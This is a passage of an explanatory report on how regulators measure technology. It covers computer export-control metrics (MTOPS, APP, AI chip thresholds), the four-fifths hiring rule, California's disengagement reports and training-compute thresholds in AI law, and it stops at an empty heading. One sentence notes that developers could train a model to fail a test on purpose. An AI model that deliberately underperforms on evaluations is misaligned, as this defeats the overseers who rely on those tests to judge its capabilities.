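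GAO objected that the administration was following the market without asking what the computers could do for a foreign military. A Pentagon-backed study had listed 172 military uses for computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's August 2000 report discussed only 22. In January 2002, President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase, which the auditors found "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

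Both administrations reasonably answered that controls could not keep a computer from a buyer who could get one elsewhere. Many military uses also needed far less speed than the limits allowed. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-cited example of the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A mass-produced Pentium chip soon had about four times that rating.

### Congress puts the metric into law

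In the late 1990s, Russia reportedly evaded American export licensing rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre, and American officials found a Sun computer at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997, Congress responded to worries about such sales with section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, reproduced in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code.

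The section required a company to notify the Commerce Department before exporting a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Five officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the company needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report on the availability of similar computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. The new figure could take effect only 180 days later. The administration could raise the separate limit in the table, above which every sale to tier 3 needed a licence, without this wait.

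There was a six-month wait before each increase took effect, which was a long time for a level that needed to double every year. The administration announced a notification level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999 and started enforcing it in February 2000. By then it was asking for 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later it asked for 28,000, which took effect on 26 February 2001. That level lasted 22 days, because Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days and the next increase, to 85,000, took effect on 20 March. The last of these dates are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

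The outdated figures wasted officials' time. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls. But some of the notices were useful. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing cited GAO's finding that more than 10 per cent of notices had led the government to demand a formal licence application on security grounds.

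President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls on high-performance computers because they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because the law required it, and advised the next administration to seek repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal, 217 to 207.

### What the reviewers found

GAO reported in December 2000 that government experts and computer companies considered MTOPS "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. It ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory and how fast data moved between the machine's parts. Two computers with the same real performance could therefore face different rules.

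Clusters were a bigger problem, because engineers could connect many ordinary computers, each too slow to need a licence, and divide a large calculation among them. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President set the following year. GAO's examples included a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

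A cluster could not do everything a supercomputer could. Livermore's analysts estimated that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Clusters also took a lot of labour to run, and some problems could not be split into parts. If any of those problems mattered to a military, a limit on single machines could still be somewhat useful.

Two other panels reached similar conclusions in 2001. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would work better than MTOPS. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, thought no measure of hardware would work and wanted to drop the controls.

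Experts disagreed about MTOPS even before Congress wrote it into law. A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded that technological change made it a poor benchmark for export controls. In December 1997, a month after the law passed, specialists from government, industry and academia met and still judged it effective for a single processor, although a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They recommended re-evaluating any such metric every two years. But Congress had already named the metric in the statute and given the President explicit power to change only the level.

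### Adjusted peak performance

Commerce's technical advisers looked for a replacement. Counting processors would have been simpler, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. Another option was Linpack, a standard test program, but its results depended on the operating system, and designers might have found ways around any particular test. Other experts suggested using the Top 500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful computers, and requiring a licence only for machines fast enough to make the list. This relative threshold would have moved with the frontier without anyone having to amend it. None of the options the advisers studied solved the problem of clusters.

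In 2004 a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a new formula, according to GAO's web page for *Export Controls* (2000). They called it adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the peak speed of each processor in trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. Officials based the weights roughly on the share of peak speed each kind reached in practice. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

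The Bureau's guide compares two systems that use the same processor, which runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle. The processor's peak speed is 0.0052 trillion operations per second, which is multiplied by 0.3 to give 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer links 1,024 of these processors through its own special network, so an exporter adds up all their ratings to get 1.6 WT. For an ordinary cluster, the exporter counts only the fastest single computer, so a cluster of four-processor computers rates 0.00624 WT, however many computers it contains. The Cray therefore exceeded the new limit of 0.75 WT, while a cluster with just as many processors rated less than a hundredth of that limit.

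The new metric therefore did not fix the problem that had worried GAO most. Officials stopped trying to limit how much computing power a country could assemble and concentrated on special-order machines that few companies could make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the world's fastest computers. It argued that MTOPS had rated cheap, widely available machines as equivalent to the ones that mattered for national security, and had overstated the scientific capability of ordinary systems by up to a factor of two.

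The United States and Japan proposed APP to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinated their export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously in December 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought Congress might also have to approve the change, because the 1997 law referred to MTOPS. Instead, President George W. Bush used his power under section 1211 to set a new level, which he announced in the new unit on 3 February 2006. The Bureau's rule took effect on 24 April. Congress never rewrote the section, which still refers to a composite theoretical performance of 2,000 MTOPS.

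Replacing MTOPS was easier than replacing GWP100 would be. Exporters gained a formula they could usually calculate from published specifications, and security officials could focus on fewer machines. A licence decision concerns one sale, so no country had a long-term target in MTOPS that would need renegotiating. To convert its other limits, the Bureau found a chip at the old limit, rated it with the new formula and rounded up. For example, an Intel 386 ran at about 6 MTOPS, so the 6 MTOPS limit became 0.00001 WT. During this work, officials noticed that they had "repeatedly overlooked" a limit of 500 MTOPS in the rules on processing applications when they raised the others.

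Specialists widely accepted the flaw by 2000 but had no agreed alternative until 2004, which governments then adopted within two years. MTOPS was therefore outdated for a long time but locked in only briefly, if at all. The requirement to report to Congress has lasted longer. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, but the President's report reached Congress only in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Later reports came about three months after the 2011 agreement and about six months after the 2015 agreement. The dates are in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

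In December 2021 the members agreed to raise the limit from 29 to 70 WT. The United States applied the increase 15 months later, after a January 2023 report and the 60-day wait, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members expected the new limit to allow for only a few years' growth.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

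When the Bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it again needed a metric. The main rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold reflected developers' practice of training AI models on large groups of connected chips.

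Companies then designed products to fit under these limits, and the Bureau rewrote the metric in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and kept the measure of computing speed, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest category covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. A second category covered some less powerful chips.

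Measuring density makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a total processing performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. A company could split the design into two chips, each with a performance of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Both would be under the 4,800 limit, but each would still have a density of 6, so the strictest controls would apply.

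The Bureau made this change in about a year because it could write the rule without waiting for Congress or the other Wassenaar members. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy for some sales to China by considering applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write stored data, and slow memory access was one of the things MTOPS had ignored.

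*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the controls in April 2026 as still relying on performance thresholds. The controls are based on the assumption that the government can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips or renting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but Ansari found that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

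## The four-fifths rule in hiring and disengagement counts for self-driving cars

Before lawmakers began counting training compute, regulators used simple numbers to judge AI in hiring and self-driving cars. New York City makes employers that use hiring software publish an impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours different groups of applicants. The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule, a 1970s guideline for spotting discrimination. California made companies that tested self-driving cars report disengagements, the times when a human or the system ended automated driving.

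The four-fifths ratio and disengagement counts were easy to calculate, but specialists found both misleading. California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. The federal government is trying to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, but mainly because it objects to the legal doctrine behind them. Meanwhile, the ratio has spread to laws and software that federal agencies do not control.

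### A rule of thumb from the 1970s

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that an employer selects:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held an exam for firefighters who wanted to become captains. Sixteen of the 25 white candidates passed (64 per cent), as did 3 of the 8 black candidates (37.5 per cent). The impact ratio was 0.375 ÷ 0.64 = 0.59. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

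The rule grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court decision, which held that an employer could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 without meaning to discriminate, by using a test that excluded far more black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Officials then had to decide which disparities were large enough to pursue. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), a Californian advisory panel chose 80 per cent as a compromise between members who wanted 70 and members who wanted 90. The panel also knew that enforcement staff could not be expected to run statistical tests. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the figure in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

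The agencies kept some discretion in applying the rule. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. Even when the disparity is clear, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

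A ratio below four-fifths does not settle whether an exam is unlawful. New Haven threw out its exam results because it feared that black candidates would sue, and the candidates who had done well sued instead. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that a large disparity in pass rates did not justify discarding the results without strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case.

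### Where the ratio misleads

When there are few applicants, the impact ratio mostly reflects luck. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for eight jobs, and the employer draws the names from a hat. In 65 per cent of draws, the jobs will be split unevenly and one sex will have an impact ratio of 0.6 or less.

With many applicants, the four-fifths rule can miss a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the rule. But the gap is more than 11 standard errors, and courts often treat two or three as enough to rule out chance.

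The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and more than 98 per cent of tests were negative for both black and white officers. The impact ratio was about 0.99, but black officers tested positive several times as often as white officers, and officers who tested positive could lose their jobs. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the difference was statistically significant and that the officers did not also have to show that the results failed the four-fifths test.

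A significance test would correct the first two errors, and courts have used such tests since the 1970s. But with enough applicants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. This is a good reason to use the test and the four-fifths rule together, as the Guidelines allow.

### From guidance to software

Computer scientists took up the ratio without most of these qualifications. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the 80 per cent rule into a formal definition of disparate impact and developed ways to alter data so that a program would meet the rule. IBM's free fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has a metric called "disparate impact" that is the ratio of two selection rates. The hiring-software company pymetrics published its own tool for running the four-fifths test.

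Watkins, McKenna and Chen argued in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022) that computer scientists had mistaken one part of a legal process for the whole. Investigators used the ratio to decide whether a hiring practice deserved a closer look, but in software toolkits it became a standard for developers to meet, sometimes in fields such as lending where the employment guidelines had never applied. A developer who reaches 0.8 may wrongly conclude that the software is lawful.

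Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex. A developer who raises one group's scores to reach a ratio of 0.8 may therefore be breaking the law.

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that labeling inequitable outcomes "fair" under a narrow definition can itself make inequities worse. The impact ratio is a loose version of equal selection rates, the measure that did harm in the loan simulations Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite. It also does not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job.

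### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

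The city's law borrows the ratio from the federal four-fifths rule but sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone suing under other laws.

The method of calculation matters more for software than it did for exams, because many tools give a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the city's rules define a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women are above the median. The scoring rates are 55 and 42.5 per cent, so the women's published impact ratio is 0.77. But if the employer interviews only the 50 people with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men, the selection rates are 6.7 and 2.5 per cent. The women's impact ratio for interviews is then 0.375, about half the published figure.

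An audit of one tool can also miss a disparity in the whole hiring process, since impact ratios multiply from one stage to the next. If women have a ratio of 0.85 when software sorts the applications and 0.85 again at interview, each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72, which fails it.

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the city's definition covers a tool only if it largely determines the decision. An employer whose managers give other factors more weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't check.

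The city did little to check compliance either. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. A better formula would not have helped much here, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether they have to publish figures that could embarrass them.

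### The federal retreat

The federal government began to abandon the doctrine behind the ratio in 2025. In January the EEOC took down its guidance on AI hiring tools, in which it had warned employers that passing the four-fifths test did not make a tool lawful. In April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC later decided to stop investigating disparate-impact cases. Its only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

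In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) replied on 9 June that the reading was unconstitutional, as were the Uniform Guidelines. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the opinion called the Guidelines' procedure for validating a hiring test "incomprehensible" and said it went far beyond what Title VII requires. The opinion also said that workers should have to prove which policy caused a disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

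The opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and workers can sue even if the EEOC won't.

Two weeks after the opinion, another part of the government renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, without changing them. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the EEOC had announced the renewal in October 2024, under President Biden, and received no comments during the 60-day comment period. Employers were therefore still supposed to keep the data for calculating impact ratios, even though the Justice Department considered the Guidelines unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*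 points out that some state laws may require the same data.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC says rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

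### California's disengagement reports

California's first rules for testing self-driving cars took effect in 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to oversee a technology with almost no safety record, and crashes were too rare to provide one quickly. Kalra and Paddock showed how rare in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. Americans were then dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them without a single death for

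−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

Disengagements happened far more often, so they could serve as a proxy. Each company had to report every year the number of disengagements, their causes and how far its cars had driven. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology failed or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately.

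Companies had to decide for themselves what safe operation required. At first Apple counted almost every time its drivers took over, and reported a disengagement roughly every mile. In July 2018 it began counting only the takeovers it considered important, and reported about one every 2,000 miles. Even the DMV described its rule inconsistently. In 2026 it wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the regulation's definition.

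Journalists nevertheless divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. These were the leading figures for 2019:

| Company | Miles driven in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

News outlets reported that Baidu, a Chinese company, had overtaken Waymo, Google's sister company, though Baidu had reported one disengagement every 206 miles a year earlier. Its lead rested on only six disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 8,000 miles to one in 49,000, so it was unclear from the figures which company was ahead.

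The companies also drove on different roads. Cruise tested mainly in the crowded centre of San Francisco, where a car meets more cyclists and double-parked lorries than it would on a quiet suburban street. Waymo did much of its driving in Arizona, which California's reports did not cover. A company could improve its figure by avoiding difficult streets, though its engineers would learn less.

The most serious complaint was that the metric rewarded drivers for not intervening. A cautious test driver takes over early, but each takeover made the company look worse. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that this could lead companies to discourage interventions, which would endanger everyone else on the road. Jacobs compares this kind of feedback to teaching to the test. In early 2020 Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements showed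 whether a car was ready for commercial use, and Waymo said disengagements gave no relevant insight into its system. The technology site The Verge ran the headline *Everyone Hates California's Self-Driving Car Reports*.

The companies had an interest in discrediting a number that embarrassed some of them every year. Still, their argument was sound, and independent researchers agreed with it. The reports were more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as it kept the same definition of a disengagement and tested on the same kind of route.

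### What replaced them

The rules that the California DMV proposed in April 2025 still used disengagements. A company seeking to expand its driverless testing permit would have had to report its disengagements for the past year and explain the cause of each. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) presented this information as evidence for the company's claim that its cars could operate safely without a driver.

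The industry opposed the plan during the public comment period, arguing that drivers often disengage the system for routine reasons and that other measures were more closely related to safety. The DMV gave way, and its revised draft of December 2025 replaced the annual reports with reports on individual incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The state adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls them the most significant update since 2018.

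The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets out several new measures in place of the old count:

- **System failures.** When a test driver is on board, the company reports each time the driver takes over because a malfunction has left the system unable to drive reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** When a car has no driver, the company reports each time it gets stuck.
- **Hard braking.** The company reports when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car that drops from 40 to 33 miles per hour in half a second would qualify.

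Companies must also report their mileage every month, along with any crashes that federal rules require them to report. The DMV gave them 120 days after the rules took effect to set up the new reports on failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage.

The department had evidently learned from the rankings. It narrowed the definition of hard braking partly because reports of harmless braking could mislead the public about safety. Before testing without a driver, a company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and the evidence supporting it. Companies must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before moving to the next, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

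Under the new measures, companies still have to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction. If a car with working sensors and software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes, the company might call that an ordinary precaution and leave it out of the count. Companies have less discretion over hard braking because a computer can detect it from speed data. But hard braking can mean either that the car nearly made a mistake or that it reacted well to someone else's. Journalists can also divide the new counts by the monthly mileage and publish another ranking.

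### Who could change the metrics

The DMV could replace disengagement counts by itself because they were in its own regulations. The change took about a year from the first proposal to the final rules, although the criticism had been prominent for at least five years before that. The California Legislature nearly made the change harder with *AB3061*, a bill from its 2023–2024 session that would have written disengagement reports into statute and extended them to cars already in commercial service. If the bill had become law, the DMV would have needed the legislature's help to drop the reports, much as American officials needed Congress to end the reporting rules for computer exports.

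Little depended on disengagement counts. Journalists used them for annual rankings and researchers lost a data series when the counts ended, but no permit required a particular number. The companies required to file the reports wanted them abolished. Judged by the four questions about lock-in, the metric outlasted its usefulness by some years because the agency was slow, though no law prevented it from acting sooner.

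Nobody has comparable power over the four-fifths rule. The EEOC can withdraw its own guidance, but it acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so it can't order courts to use a better test or to ignore this one. New York's consumer protection department controls the formula in the city's audits and could change its rules to require a significance test or a more realistic cut-off. Software developers can keep the ratio in their toolkits whatever either agency does.

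More people also depend on the four-fifths ratio. Employers use it to check their own hiring, auditors sell reports based on it, and workers' lawyers cite it when they sue. It suits them because anyone can calculate it from two percentages, which was also why the Californian panel liked it. Courts have never had to rely on it alone, so it is not locked in as a legal test of discrimination. It is closer to being locked in as a convention, because each of these groups has a reason to keep using a figure the others recognise.

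## Why AI laws measure training compute, and what has weakened the measure

The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both singled out models by their training compute, which was then a fairly good guide to capability. Developers have since found ways to improve models with little or no extra training compute. The measure's defenders call it a crude guide to danger but think it is the best way to choose which models officials should examine first.

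### The case for training compute

The most detailed defence of using training compute is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). It starts from scaling laws, in which researchers have found that a model's loss falls predictably as its training compute rises. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and models with a lower loss tend to do better at other tasks. More capable models can do more harm when misused, and more people come to depend on them.

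Training compute is therefore three steps away from risk, from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and each step loses information. If each step had a correlation of 0.8, with unrelated errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, partly because harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

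The other advantages of measuring training compute are practical. Developers can estimate it in advance, so a regulator can require protection against theft while training is still under way. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can't easily reduce training compute without making the model worse, whereas they could train a model to fail a test on purpose. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high enough threshold leaves out most start-ups and universities.

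Two of these advantages are weaker than they look. The number of operations that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so smaller companies can eventually afford to train models that exceed any fixed threshold. Although outsiders could in principle check the figures, Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own reports and had no independent technical way to verify them.

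Heim and Koessler mainly argue that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards their developers need. If a model proves harmless, its developer should be able to drop precautions already taken. Federal investigators used the four-fifths rule as a similar first filter before software developers turned it into a target. Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI rules, including those on copyright, privacy and discrimination, because the harms those rules address don't depend on the size of the training run.

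### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that the number needed fell by a factor of about three each year, a figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) repeats.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher estimate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, S, and related it to training compute:

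S = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of training operations, k is how much the score gains from more of them, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

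e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. Two generations of Meta's models implied a factor of 4 or 5, and a third implied 20, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious. If the factor is 6, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take fewer than 3 × 10^23 in two years, compared with about 10^24 if the factor is 3.

Small models may benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with scale. It needed about an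 eighth of the operations of an older design to reach a modest standard, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models thousands of times bigger. If they hold, small developers can't count on the same efficiency gains as the largest companies.

Better algorithms weaken the threshold more than they weaken training compute as a measure. Among models built with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is still likely to be more capable, so compute remains somewhat useful for comparing them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argued in an analysis with writers from Google DeepMind that officials could account for this progress by updating the threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs also grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International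 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while missing small ones that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

### Computation after pre-training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems.

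In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, because later training stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total, scaling laws did not describe them, and other companies often repeated them on models they had obtained. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from an earlier model, GPT-4o, with less than 10 per cent more training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Still, Epoch AI estimates that using the extra training compute for more pre-training instead would have made almost no difference.

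Post-training has also become a larger part of the total. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's training compute for post-training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI found that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training would catch up within four to seven months. It could hardly keep growing so fast after that, because it would need most of a company's chips. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the shift has gone. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had published details of how it divided its compute.

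The usual rule for calculating training compute adds pre-training and post-training together and counts every operation equally, so a model with a lower total can be the more capable one. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight, but researchers don't know what the weight should be, and it probably depends on how capable the model was before that training.

### What the counting rules leave out

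A model can benefit from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. The student learns more per operation this way than it does from ordinary text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta also used distillation to train smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Rules for counting training compute typically include the student's training but not the teacher's, so a student could stay under the limit even if its teacher was far above it.

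Synthetic data causes a similar problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter as much computation as phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Biden's order, unlike the AI Act, did not count such computation. Newer methods are harder to classify. For example, the developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create whole practice exercises, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

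Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during post-training. OpenAI's researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch AI, existing rules don't count the computation that goes into reward models.

Erben and colleagues suggest counting an operation as training compute if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This test would count the computation a teacher model does to guide a student model, though apparently not the teacher's own earlier training. It would settle many disputes about method, but each exclusion also gives developers a reason to move work into the excluded category.

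Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a case that is harder to settle, in which a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model's capability depends on the old model's discovery, but none of the old model's operations went into training the new one. Developers are trying to automate much of AI research, so regulators may well have to decide cases like this.

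### Computation spent on answering

A trained model can also give better answers if it does more work on each question, such as by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by attempting the problem many times and keeping the best result. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, which someone can identify if the answers can be checked.

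The training figure doesn't include the computation a model does when it answers. A model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many, but the law treats the model the same way in both cases. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no mention of this computation in the thresholds of the AI Act or Biden's order, or in Britain's voluntary approach. As an illustration, it describes a capability that would normally need 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 in a model that did more computation per answer.

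Tools have a similar effect. A model that can search the web or run its own code can do things that it couldn't do without these tools. Even a perfect count of training operations would miss computation and tools added after training, so training compute is a weaker measure of what a model can do.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to answer questions. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the operations would get the same score if it used ten times as many to answer. But companies and users can choose how much compute to use for each question after the model exists. A regulator using this measure would therefore lose the main benefit of training compute, which is knowing the figure in advance.

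### Hooker's criticism and the two-stage defence

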